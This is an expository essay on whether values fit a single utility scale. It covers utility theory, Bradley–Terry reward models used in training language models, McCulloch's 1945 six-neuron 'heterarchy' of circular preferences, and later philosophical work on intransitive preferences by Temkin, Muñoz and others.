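# Circular preferences, Goodhart's law and the case against a single scale of value

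## What a single scale of value is and when one exists

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices fit together with its beliefs and desires. Much of decision theory and machine learning assumes that everything an agent values can be placed on one numerical scale, so that choosing well means picking the option with the highest number. Three lines of argument challenge this assumption. Some preferences are circular, so no option ranks highest. Some values may not be comparable with one another. And a number used to measure value may stop tracking it once the number becomes a target, a tendency called Goodhart's law. How much each argument can establish depends on what the scale is and what conditions an agent's preferences must meet for one to exist.

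### Preferences and utility functions

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an agent prefers one option to another when it finds the first more desirable or more worth choosing. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the theory with a choice among an apple, a banana and chocolate. Suppose someone prefers the apple to the banana and the banana to the chocolate.

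Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who would be equally happy with an apple or a banana is indifferent, but someone who cannot say how the two compare has incomplete preferences. Preferences are transitive if an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. For example, a snacker with transitive preferences who prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate also prefers the apple to the chocolate.

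A utility function assigns a real number to each option. Of any two options, the one the agent prefers has the higher number, and if the agent is indifferent between them, their numbers are equal. For the three snacks, the numbers could be 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 7 and −4.

Now change one preference, so that the person would rather have the chocolate than the apple. The preferences form a circle, and no utility function fits them. With A, B and C for the apple, the banana and the chocolate, the numbers would have to satisfy

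u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A),

which makes u(A) greater than itself.

For any finite set of options, a utility function exists exactly when the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. One proof gives each option a score equal to the number of options, including itself, that it is at least as good as. If the agent prefers the apple to the banana and the banana to the chocolate, the apple gets 3, the banana 2 and the chocolate 1. Whenever the agent prefers A to B, transitivity guarantees that A is at least as good as everything B is at least as good as. A is also at least as good as itself, but B is not at least as good as A, so A has the higher score. Completeness is necessary because any two numbers are either equal or ordered, so assigning numbers to two options the agent cannot compare would impose a ranking or a tie that the agent does not have.

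The theorem lets researchers test an agent without a theory of what goes on inside it. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses this test. If a language model judges A morally worse than B, B worse than C and C worse than A, no ranking by wrongness could have produced all three judgements, however good the justification for each.

The restriction to finite sets matters because complete and transitive preferences over an infinite set may have no utility function. Someone might rank jobs by safety and look at pay only to break exact ties, the way a dictionary looks at the second letter only when the first letters match. These preferences are complete and transitive, but if safety and pay both vary continuously, no utility function represents them. Every level of safety would need its own stretch of the number line to hold the different levels of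 pay, and the line can't fit that many separate stretches. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) uses such "lexicographic" orderings against the view that a single reward number suffices for intelligence. The problem doesn't arise for any finite list of jobs, so in practice it seems narrower than circularity.

Whether completeness is a demanding assumption depends on what "preference" means. Some economists define preference as choice, and on that definition completeness is almost guaranteed, because a person who has to choose will choose something. Most philosophers treat a preference as a judgement that explains the choice, and people can lack such a judgement, so their preferences can be incomplete.

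According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists once largely took utility to be an amount of pleasure, from which preferences followed. The economist Vilfredo Pareto objected that no one had an accurate way to measure pleasure, and argued that social scientists should keep to comparisons. In the modern theory, preferences come first and utility numbers summarise them, so someone can have a utility function without consulting a number when they choose.

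### Ordinal and cardinal scales

An ordinal scale, such as one that assigns three options the numbers 3, 2 and 1, records only their order, so arithmetic on it is meaningless. For example, an even chance of two prizes with ordinal utilities 2 and 4 has an average utility of 3, while an even chance of two prizes with utilities 0 and 5 has an average of 2.5, so the first gamble seems better. But relabelling the top prize from 5 to 10 keeps the prizes in the same order and raises the second average to 5, which makes the second gamble seem better.

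A cardinal scale also records how large the gaps between options are. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed measuring these gaps with lotteries. The snacker compares a banana for certain with a gamble between the apple and the chocolate, and the odds are adjusted until the two seem equally good. If that happens when the apple has a probability of 3/4, the banana sits three quarters of the way up from the chocolate to the apple. The banana is then at 0.75 if the chocolate is set at 0 and the apple at 1, or at 4 if they are set at 1 and 5. As with Celsius and Fahrenheit, the choice of zero and unit is arbitrary and doesn't affect the relative sizes of the gaps. Because each person's zero and unit are arbitrary, one person's 0.75 has no fixed relation to another's.

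The procedure assumes that people value a gamble at its expected utility, the average of the prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that some utility function exists such that an agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility if and only if the agent's preferences over gambles meet four conditions. The preferences must be complete and transitive, as before. They must also be continuous, which means that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Finally, they must satisfy independence. For example, if the agent prefers an apple to a banana, the agent must also prefer a coin flip that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to a flip of the same coin that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.

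People also dispute the last two conditions. Continuity seems to require that some risk of death is small enough to be worth taking for $10, which many people deny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory answers that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped.

The economist Maurice Allais gave a tougher counterexample to independence, which can be shown with a draw from 100 tickets. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 whatever the ticket, and the other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the certain $2,400. The second choice is identical except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, and many of the same people now choose the option with the $2,500 prize. Switching violates independence, because the only change was to a part that both options shared.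 Someone who switches cannot be maximising expected utility over these sums, but they may still have an ordinal utility function, because the pattern isn't circular.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal, needs more than the four conditions above. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward received over time. The four conditions guarantee a number for each whole history of events. To split that number into rewards that depend only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, that adding the same experience to the start of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that experience. They neither affirm nor reject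 the hypothesis, but state the conditions under which it holds. This seems the right way to treat the single scale in general. The conditions are both necessary and sufficient, so anyone who denies that an agent has such a scale should be able to name the condition that fails.

### One number can depend on many things

A utility function can include any number of considerations, so the fact that people care about many things is not an objection to it. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes a public transport system that should keep both journey times and pollution low. If economists can price the working time that commuters lose, and a market prices the pollution, the planner can express both in money and minimise the total. Roijers and colleagues call the rule that combines the objectives into a single number a scalarization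 function. In the simplest case, it multiplies each objective by a weight and adds up the results.

The dispute is over whether different values can always be converted into a single unit. Someone who doubts this can accept that time and pollution convert into money and still deny that friendship, justice and beauty all convert into the same unit.

### Noisy choices and the Bradley–Terry model

Real choosers are inconsistent. The same person may take the apple on Monday and the banana on Tuesday, and no fixed utility function predicts both choices. The usual repair is a random utility model, in which each choice follows a utility function that varies at random from one choice to the next. The version that matters most for AI is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and which the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had studied in the 1920s. It gives each option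 a score u and sets the probability of choosing A over B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(u(B) − u(A))).

If the apple scores 2 and the banana 1, the person picks the apple with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, which equals the logarithm of the odds, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it.

In this model, how often a person picks the apple over the banana and the banana over the chocolate determines how often they pick the apple over the chocolate. If the chocolate scores 0, the first two rates are both 73%, so the third must be 88%. The model still allows circles to arise by chance. With these scores and three independent choices, a person would pick the apple over the banana, the banana over the chocolate and the chocolate over the apple about 6% of the time. Seeing someone choose in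 a circle once is therefore weak evidence that their preferences are circular.

### Reward models

Developers of AI systems use the Bradley–Terry model to turn human choices into a training signal. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe the standard procedure in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Annotators see a prompt and two responses from a language model, and mark the one they prefer without scoring either. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give every response a score. For each pair, the training penalty is log(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the preferred response's score minus the other's. The penalty is 0.31 if the preferred response scores one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes this as the most common way to train a reward model. *From Approximation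 to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility, since the data determine only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt.

The developers next train the language model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, this multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(βr), where r is its reward and β sets how strongly training favours high rewards. At β = 10, scoring half a point higher multiplies a response's odds against another by about 150, so small errors in the scores can have large effects. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chat system that follows this design. A Bradley–Terry reward model built on Llama 3.1 70B scores each response separately, and those scores guide the training. The developers also trained a model that reads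 two responses side by side and picks the better one, but they used it only for evaluation.

Reward models assume that a single reward determines human preference, which *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) calls a strong assumption. The fitting procedure does not check it. When annotators disagree, the procedure treats the disagreement as noise around a shared scale and still returns scores. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the scores, the reward model ranks responses by how often the annotators prefer each one to a randomly drawn alternative, a voting rule known as the Borda count. This ranking may be a sensible compromise, but the existence of a reward model is no evidence that the annotators share a scale, or that any individual annotator has one.

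### Three claims about the single scale

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) find that researchers throughout AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, assume a utility or reward function. Objections to this assumption often fail to separate three claims that need different evidence.

One objection to a single scale of value is that no such scale exists. This is a claim about the preferences themselves. Circular preferences support it most directly, because they break transitivity. Options that the agent cannot compare also support it, because they break completeness. Each argument applies only to the options involved. A circle among three snacks rules out a utility function for any set that contains all three, but the same person may still be able to rank jobs or governments on a single scale.

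A single scale of value may exist even if no one can write it down. Roijers and colleagues describe a proposed train line that would shorten journeys but spoil a beautiful view. The designer may be unable to put a figure on the loss of beauty, and a committee may be unable to agree on one. Roijers and colleagues nonetheless assume that whoever finally picks a plan is applying some conversion between the two, perhaps without knowing it, so in their view the scale exists even though no one can state its formula. Similarly, when a person cannot rank two options only because they lack information or have not reflected enough, a complete ranking may still exist, but a gap that would survive any amount of reflection is evidence against the scale.

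The remaining claim, that no scale should be maximised, is about what to do, and Goodhart's law is the main argument for it. The law concerns proxies, which are measurable quantities that people maximise in place of what they value. It gives no reason to think that there is no true scale. If anything, it suggests that there is one, since a proxy can only go wrong if some outcomes are better than others. Someone could accept all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and still refuse to let a powerful system maximise any measure that anyone has written down so far.

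## McCulloch's 1945 argument that values have no common scale

The American psychiatrist Warren McCulloch argued for the boldest of these claims, that no scale exists, in a five-page paper called *A Heterarchy of Values Determined by the Topology of Nervous Nets* (1945). He asked what kind of nervous system would produce circular preferences and found that six nerve cells would be enough. An organism wired this way would choose in a circle every time, without confusion or error, so no scale of value could describe its choices. From this he drew the much broader conclusion that "for values there can be no common scale".

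### Purposive acts as closed circuits

McCulloch started from the reflex. When a load stretches a muscle, receptors in the muscle send impulses to the central nervous system, which sends back impulses that make the muscle shorten. The disturbance travels in a loop and ends where it began. He called such a loop a drome and thought that every purposive act depends on one. *Finality and Form in Nervous Activity* (1952) gives the example of a cat hunting a mouse. Impulses from the cat's empty stomach start the hunt, and eating the mouse fills the stomach and stops the impulses. Part of this loop runs through the outside world, but it is still closed, and its goal is the state that brings it to rest.

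An animal has many such circuits, and some of the acts they control are incompatible. Swallowing while inhaling, for example, could kill it. McCulloch inferred that choice requires a link through which one circuit can inhibit another. If an animal that could eat or flee starts to flee, the circuit for fleeing has inhibited the circuit for eating. McCulloch thought a science of value had to rest on observed choices, so he treated the dominance of one circuit over another as the physical form of a preference.

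McCulloch then considered an animal whose ends form a ranking. He drew its circuits as nested rings, each dominating all the rings inside it, and held that such a net can be drawn on a plane without crossings. This is a hierarchy, and McCulloch drew on the word's priestly origin. The animal pursues each end for its own sake, as something like a sacred thing, and each end takes priority over every end below it. The ranking has a top and a bottom, and the preferences are transitive.

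In his view, anyone who asserts a hierarchy of values asserts that values are "magnitudes of some one kind", as lengths are. That claim seems too strong, since a ranking yields only an ordinal scale, while lengths also have meaningful differences and ratios. But his argument depends only on the converse. Magnitudes of one kind always have an order, so preferences that have no order cannot reflect such magnitudes.

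### The six-neuron net

Suppose instead that the animal prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. McCulloch's net for this animal has six neurons, two for each of three circuits. A branch from A's circuit inhibits B's, a branch from B's inhibits C's, and a branch from C's inhibits A's. If A's circuit is the outermost ring and C's is the innermost, the branch from C's has to cross B's circuit to reach A's. McCulloch called this crossing a diallel. On a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, the branch can avoid the crossing by going through the hole.

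The three branches form a circle that cuts across the circuits without following any of them, so the animal still has only three purposes. McCulloch used the word "heterarchy" for a set of values that inhibit one another in this way, so that none is highest. He wrote that an organism with a heterarchy is "too rich to submit to a summum bonum", the highest good that, in much of moral philosophy, takes priority over all others.

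McCulloch explained the idea more simply in a 1952 talk, *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots*. In his example, circuit A inhibits circuit B, and B inhibits a third circuit, C. The three form a hierarchy if A also inhibits C, and a heterarchy if C inhibits A instead. Both arrangements need the same number of parts, and he saw no reason to expect either to have greater survival value.

The topology matters less than the paper's title suggests, because whether a net needs a crossing is a poor guide to whether its preferences are circular. The crossing in McCulloch's circular net arises because he nested the circuits. Three circuits placed side by side on a flat page can be linked in a ring without any crossing. In the nested drawing of a ranking, a direct link from A to C would have to get past B, so the drawing avoids a crossing only if the inhibition passes inward through B's circuit.

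The case against a common scale still holds, because it doesn't depend on the drawing. Circular preferences rule out a utility function, whatever produced them. The net adds a mechanism by which an animal would choose in a circle reliably, without being muddled or inattentive. McCulloch called this "consistency of a higher order". The choices are consistent in the sense that they are repeatable, which is a weaker property than being right.

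### How many circles a brain could hold

McCulloch also tried to work out how complicated a heterarchy could become. With n nested circuits, each pair that are not neighbours can need one crossing. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, of which n − 1 are neighbours, so the largest number of crossings is

d = (n − 1)(n − 2)/2.

He gave the largest number of circularities for three to seven ends, and his figures follow the pattern 2^(n−2) − 1, with one exception.

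| Ends | Crossings | Circularities by the pattern | Circularities in McCulloch's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| 7 | 15 | 31 | 31 |

The 4 is probably a slip. If every closed chain of preferences counts as a circularity, four ends can have at most two circles of three and one circle of four, which makes 3. Written in terms of crossings, the pattern is

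D = 2^(√(2d + 1/4) − 1/2) − 1,

where D is the number of circularities.

McCulloch didn't derive this formula, and it seems to give too few circles when there are five or more ends. If five ends are arranged in a ring so that the animal prefers each one to the next two, the preferences contain five circles of three ends, five of four and two of five. That makes twelve circles, but the formula allows only seven.

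The error matters little, because McCulloch wanted only to show that the number is finite. He estimated that a human brain has about 10^10 neurons and assumed that it has fewer crossings than neurons. The formula then gives a limit more than 42,000 digits long. So a person could have far too many circular preferences to list, but they could still, in principle, be open to analysis.

### From circular choices to circular values

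If preference is defined as choice, circular choices are circular preferences, but it is less clear that they reflect circular values. McCulloch identified preference with the dominance of one circuit over another, but dominance can simply determine which act goes first. Swallowing interrupts breathing, but that doesn't mean animals value swallowing more than air. Likewise, a ring of circuits, each inhibiting the next, might determine which act goes first without reflecting what matters more to the animal.

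The circle might also come from wants that change between choices. In *Finality and Form*, McCulloch allowed that which circuit dominates may depend on how active each one is. A starving rat may choose food over a mate when a slightly hungry rat would not. If an experimenter tests one pair before the rat has eaten and another pair afterwards, the rat can choose in a circle even though its ranking is consistent at every moment. McCulloch guarded against this by requiring that the circle appear "under constant condition". The requirement is right but hard to meet, because a rat that gets food in one trial is less hungry in the next.

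Circular choices also do not show which wiring produced them. In the same work McCulloch described another net, without any inhibition, that produces them too. Its three responses form a ring, and each needs both its own stimulus and the stimulus for the next response around the ring. He conceded that he had often made nets to fit the facts "instead of seeking them in the nervous system", so the six-neuron net proves that circular preferences are easy to build but does not show how any actual brain works.

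### From one circle to no common scale

McCulloch wrote that a single instance of circular preference is enough to deny that values are magnitudes of any one kind. This is a valid argument against the view that all values lie on one scale. But "for values there can be no common scale" suggests the stronger claim that values in general can't be measured, which one circle can't establish. If an animal has ten ends and its only circle runs through A, B and C, removing any one of those three leaves a perfect ranking of the other nine.

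An animal whose preferences contain a circle can still have a highest good, or summum bonum. Suppose the six-neuron animal had a fourth end, D, that it preferred to the other three. The circle would remain, so no scale could rank all four ends, but D would be the highest good. There is no highest good only if each end loses to some other end. This is true of the original animal because it has only three ends, and all of them are in the circle.

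*Finality and Form* also argues against a common scale of value without relying on circular preferences. One reflex regulates temperature, another blood pressure, another the carbon dioxide in the blood. These quantities have different dimensions, and McCulloch thought that no notion like "strength of desire" could put them on one scale. He traced the hope of doing so to trade, in which a weight of precious metal gave unlike goods a common price, and to Plato, who looked for a similar measure of things that nobody sells. He concluded that "any common measure of all values" is "a vain superstition."

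This argument is much weaker than the one from circularity. Journey times and pollution also have different dimensions, but the transport planner could still combine them into one total. The question is whether the animal's choices between unlike ends have an order, and the units of those ends don't determine that. McCulloch also reported that psychologists had tried and failed to make a single scale for all motives, but such a scale could exist even if nobody had managed to write it down.

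### What "unpredictable" means

McCulloch wrote that an organism with the six-neuron net is "unpredictable from any theory founded on a scale of values". Its choices can still be predicted in other ways. *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) had shown that logic can describe the behaviour of any net of idealised neurons, with some additional tools for nets that contain loops. Anyone who knows the wiring of the six neurons can therefore predict every choice the animal will make. An observer who doesn't know the wiring can do nearly as well with three rules: the animal chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. A scale can get at most two of these three choices right.

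So the animal is not erratic, but the observer can no longer infer choices that nobody has yet seen. Ten ends make 45 pairs. If the animal ranks the ends, nine observations, from A over B down to I over J, determine its choices for the other 36 pairs. If its preferences may be circular anywhere, those nine observations determine none of the other choices, and the observer has to test all 45 pairs. This seems to be what McCulloch meant when he complained that theories of value were worse than intuition at "inferring the outcome of an untried choice".

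Even a full list of pairwise choices doesn't determine what the animal will do when all three acts are possible at once, whereas a utility function would identify a best option. The animal's behavior depends on how the circuits are wired. If the inhibition comes from the incoming neuron in each circuit, the three circuits block one another and the animal does nothing. If it comes from the outgoing neuron, the circuits can become active in turn.

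### McCulloch's evidence

One instance is supposed to be enough for McCulloch's argument, so it matters a lot whether he had one. He says in the 1945 paper that experimental aesthetics, economics and the study of conditioned reflexes had all produced circular preferences, but he describes no experiment. The paper's only reference is to his own 1943 paper with Pitts.

McCulloch was more specific in *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots*. He said he had found circular preferences himself when comparing three rectangles two at a time, divided respectively into two, three and five equal parts. He didn't say how many people made the comparisons or how often they repeated them. This matters because someone who finds the rectangles equally pleasing and picks at random from each pair will choose in a circle a quarter of the time.

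His other example involved "say, a hundred male rats", all deprived of food and sex for the same period. According to McCulloch, they all prefer food to sex, sex to avoiding a shock, and avoiding a shock to food. The word "say" suggests that he was illustrating a finding rather than reporting one, and he named no source.

If each rat showed the whole circle, the example would be strong. If he meant only that most rats chose this way on each pair, it would show nothing about any single rat, for a reason that appears in the same talk. Suppose three people, A, B and C, are both the only candidates and the only voters, and they sit in a ring with B to the right of A and C to the right of B. Each prefers himself to the neighbour on his right, and that neighbour to the one on his left. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The group's preferences are circular, although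 every voter has a complete and transitive ranking. A hundred rats could produce a circle in the same way.

McCulloch therefore gave too little evidence to support his conclusion, although the conclusion doesn't depend on his evidence alone. Other researchers have since looked for circular choices in people and animals under controlled conditions. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), the mathematician Kenneth May presented economists with a similar argument and experimental evidence for it. He concluded that in many economic situations utility theory cannot reflect people's preferences even approximately.

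### Later uses of "heterarchy"

McCulloch made little further use of the idea. Most of his 1952 talk concerns machines that learn the rules of chess by playing against opponents who quit whenever the machine makes an illegal move. He mentions circular preference only as an obstacle to an ethics that settles every conflict by making the lesser good give way to the greater. The chess machines have two basic desires, to play and "secondarily to win", which seems more like a small hierarchy than a circle.

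The word "heterarchy" spread further than McCulloch's argument. In *A Note on A Heterarchy of Values*, a commentary on the 1945 paper, Arbib points out that the word's dictionary meaning is the rule of an alien. In cybernetics, he writes, it came to mean a structure that "might be thought of as hierarchical, but shouldn't be". He cites the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who in 1972 stressed the importance of heterarchical control in problem-solving. The University of Tsukuba Artificial Intelligence Laboratory now uses the word for systems whose elements can have both hierarchical and networked relationships, and lists applications from ecology and archaeology to business and politics. A system can fit that description without any circular preferences, so the term's popularity is not evidence for McCulloch's conclusion.

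A smaller group of writers kept the failure of transitivity in the concept of heterarchy. Von Goldammer, Paul and Newbury (2003), in *Heterarchy*, argue that the concept properly applies to the process of deciding, when a person weighs several standpoints at once and a ranking appears only once the decision is over. They add that heterarchy can never occur in physics or chemistry. They base this partly on the word "diallel", which they trace to a Greek term for arguing in a circle. But McCulloch explained the word as "crossovers", and he defined his anomaly by choices an observer can record. Six neurons are also enough to produce heterarchy, so it is hard to see how physics could exclude it.

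The philosopher Gotthard Günther, whose work von Goldammer and colleagues build on, obtained a more definite result. In *Cognition and Volition* (1971), he used a three-valued logic to try to show that neither reason nor will is subordinate to the other. Some operations in this logic take two different values and return one of them, so each of these operations expresses a preference within each of the three pairs of values. Each pair has two possible results, so there are eight such operations. Six correspond to the six ways of ranking three values, and the other two are circular.

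Günther then built the circular operations out of ranked ones. In one construction, a ranking A, C, B and a ranking B, A, C each pick from the pair on offer, and a ranking C, B, A chooses between their picks:

| Pair on offer | Pick by A, C, B | Pick by B, A, C | Final choice by C, B, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | B |
| B or C | C | B | C |
| A or C | A | A | A |

When the first two rankings agree, their choice stands, and when they disagree, the third decides, so the procedure is a majority vote. It ranks B above A, C above B, and A above C. This is McCulloch's three-candidate election with the circle reversed. An agent could therefore choose in a circle even though each part of its decision-making has its own scale.

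## How stable values can produce circular preferences

Günther got circular preferences by applying majority rule to three rankings, none of them circular. Economists and philosophers have found several other ways to get the same result. In each, the agent applies the same standards to every pair of options, so someone can choose in a circle without having changed their mind or stopped paying attention. The cases differ a good deal in what the agent would have to give up to break the circle.

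### Majority rule among voters and among values

In Condorcet's paradox, every voter has a transitive ranking, but the majority's preferences are circular. McCulloch's three candidates sitting in a ring were an example. Pooling the preferences of many annotators can produce the same result.

Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, swaps the voters for values, a move May had already made in 1954. Suppose a reader judges three philosophers by depth, elegance and funniness, and gives them these scores:

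| | Depth | Elegance | Funniness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Ellie | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Fumi | 0 | 1 | 2 |

If the reader prefers whoever does better on most counts, they prefer Dina to Ellie for depth and funniness, Ellie to Fumi for depth and elegance, and Fumi to Dina for elegance and funniness. These preferences are circular even though they all belong to one person and the scores never change.

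Adding up the scores removes the circle, because Dina gets 11, Ellie 7 and Fumi 3. Unlike addition, majority rule wrongly ignores how large the differences are. Fumi beats Dina with two one-point leads, although Dina is ahead by ten points on depth, and Fumi would still win if Dina were ahead by ten million. For this reason, Muñoz finds the rule implausible for values and uses it only to show that a circle is possible.

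But a total means something only if a point of depth is worth a point of funniness. Suppose the reader can only rank the philosophers on each count. Scoring each ranking 2, 1, 0 gives all three philosophers a total of 3, and any other total depends on numbers the reader doesn't have. The economist Kenneth Arrow objected to adding up different people's utilities on similar grounds. So the additive reply is strong for an agent who has exchange rates between values, but much weaker against someone who denies having any.

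### Thresholds

Under a more natural rule, one consideration decides between the options if they differ a lot in it, and another decides if they don't. Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, invents the word "ertnog" to illustrate such a rule. One object is more ertnog than another if it is at least two inches taller. If their heights differ by less than two inches, the heavier object is more ertnog.

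| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height (inches) | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Mass (pounds) | 5 | 4 | 3 |

A is more ertnog than B, and B is more ertnog than C, because each pair is close in height and so is compared by mass. But C is two inches taller than A, so C is more ertnog than A.

This rule resembles ranking jobs by safety and then by pay, but that ranking is transitive because pay broke only exact ties. If A ties exactly with B, and B with C, then A ties with C, but two near-ties in a row can add up to a large gap. For preferences to be circular, the threshold also has to apply to the difference between two options. If every object of at least 13 inches outranked every shorter one, and mass settled all other comparisons, there would be no circle. The psychologist Amos Tversky used a rule that can produce circular preferences in a well-known 1969 experiment on human choices.

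The philosopher Larry Temkin reports a similar problem from his own life. As Muñoz retells it, Temkin could go without a fireplace, buy a fairly comfortable one for $800, or buy a more comfortable one for $1,100. The $1,100 fireplace seemed better than the $800 one, because the extra comfort was worth more than $300. The $800 fireplace seemed better than none, because its comfort was worth more than $800. Yet having none seemed better than buying the $1,100 fireplace, because that was too much to spend on any amount of fireside comfort.

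Addition also rules out this circle. If the first fireplace provides more than $800 worth of comfort and the upgrade adds more than $300 worth, the better fireplace provides more than $1,100 worth, so Temkin should buy it. He can keep all three preferences only by denying that the comfort has a fixed price. A strict budget of $1,000 wouldn't justify them either, because it would also have ruled out the better fireplace when he compared it with the cheaper one. The most likely explanation seems to be that an extra $300 feels small when he is already buying a fireplace and $1,100 feels large when he isn't, though the arithmetic doesn't show which feeling is mistaken.

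### Dice that beat one another in a circle

Temkin also gave an example with three dice, in a footnote to a 1987 paper. Die A has the faces 6, 6, 6, 2, 2, 2. Die B has 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, and die C has 6, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3. When two dice roll against each other there are 36 equally likely results. Each of A's three sixes beats all six faces of B, which makes 18 wins. Each of A's three twos ties with B's only two and loses to the other five faces, which makes 3 ties and 15 losses. The other pairs work the same way:

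| Roll | First die wins | Second die wins | Ties | Odds for the first die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 18 | 15 | 3 | 6 to 5 |
| B against C | 14 | 13 | 9 | 14 to 13 |
| C against A | 18 | 15 | 3 | 6 to 5 |

So A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A.

A gambler who bets on A against B and on C against A does not yet have circular preferences, because the gambler simply wants to win and the two bets are different options with different odds. The preferences become circular if the gambler will be paid the number rolled in dollars and always picks whichever of two dice is more likely to pay more. *The voting paradox … with a single voter* (Butler and Blavatskyy, 2019) treats such cases as Condorcet's paradox inside one person and argues that circular choices can be justified.

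The comparison with voting is exact. If all three dice roll at once there are 216 equally likely results, and each can count as a voter who favours whichever die shows the higher number. A then beats B by 108 votes to 90, B beats C by 84 to 78, and C beats A by 108 to 90, with the ties abstaining. (Muñoz suggests a smaller electorate of six, with each die's faces sorted from highest to lowest, but B and C then tie at two votes each.)

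The rule is a flawed way to choose among gambles, for the same reason that majority rule over values is flawed. Die A pays $4 on average, while B and C each pay about $3.67. Someone who picks C over A gives up about 33 cents a roll for a better chance of coming out slightly ahead. The case for averaging is stronger here than it was with depth and funniness, because the dimensions already share a unit, the dollar. Over many rolls, total winnings depend almost entirely on the average.

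### Values that depend on the comparison

Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, explains circles differently, by contrasting two views of what makes an outcome good. On the Internal Aspects View, an outcome's value depends only on its own features, so a judge could score each outcome separately and then compare the scores. On the Essentially Comparative View, the considerations that matter, or how much they matter, can depend on the alternative, so the same outcome can have one value when compared with B and another when compared with C. Temkin argues that the Internal Aspects View supports transitivity, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must score higher than C. He argues that the Essentially Comparative View gives no reason to expect transitivity.

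The strongest candidates for comparative value involve people who may never exist. Many people find it plausible that one outcome is better than another if it is better for someone and worse for no one, and that an outcome can't be better or worse for a person who would not exist in the other. Muñoz applies this principle to three possible worlds, with numbers for how well each person's life goes:

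| | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan | 10 | 5 | does not exist |
| Betty | does not exist | 20 | 5 |
| Chico | 5 | does not exist | 20 |

Only Alan exists in both A and B, and he is better off in A. Only Betty exists in both B and C, and she is better off in B. Only Chico exists in both C and A, and he is better off in C. On Temkin's account, Alan's happiness adds to the value of A when the alternative is B but adds nothing when the alternative is C. A utilitarian would instead add up the happiness in each, get 15 for A, 25 for B and 25 for C, and conclude that B and C are equally good and both better than A.

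Muñoz's main result is that preferences can be circular even if values don't shift in this way. He splits the Internal Aspects View into three claims: one option is better than another exactly when its value is higher, an option's value stays the same whatever the alternative, and values can be ranked like numbers on a line. Together these entail transitivity, by the same reasoning that showed no utility function can fit a circle. Without the third claim, the proof fails. Dina's value can be the triple (10, 0, 1) and stay the same whether her rival is Ellie or Fumi. The circle comes from the rule for comparing triples. So fixed values guarantee transitivity only if they also reduce to one dimension.

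Putting values on a single number line guarantees transitive preferences, but it isn't necessary for them. Someone who ranks jobs by safety and uses pay only to break exact ties has transitive preferences, even though their two-dimensional values fit no utility function. The guarantee also explains less than it may seem to, because for any finite set of options that the agent can compare, a number line exists exactly when the preferences are transitive. Pointing to the number line therefore comes close to restating transitivity. Muñoz partly acknowledges this. He says the real source of transitivity would be some fault in the rules that produce circular preferences, other than the fact that they produce them, and he leaves the search for such a fault open.

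Persson had argued earlier, in *Internal or External Grounds for the Nontransitivity of "Better/Worse than"*, that the Internal Aspects View can allow circles, though he reached this conclusion by a different route. Temkin (2014) answered in *Reply to Persson* that Persson's version gives up many features of practical reasoning that attract people to the view. Temkin could say much the same to Muñoz, but that objection would only concern whether Muñoz's version should be called an Internal Aspects View, and the philosophers' scores would still produce a circle without changing.

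It may be impossible to tell the two explanations apart from preferences alone. Muñoz points out that comparative values can produce any circle that fixed values can, if the winner of each comparison gets a value of 1 and the loser 0. He still prefers fixed values for the three worlds, because Betty's happiness is part of what makes world B good, whether or not she would exist otherwise. Someone who thinks a theory of value consists only of its verdicts about which options are better will see no difference between the two explanations.

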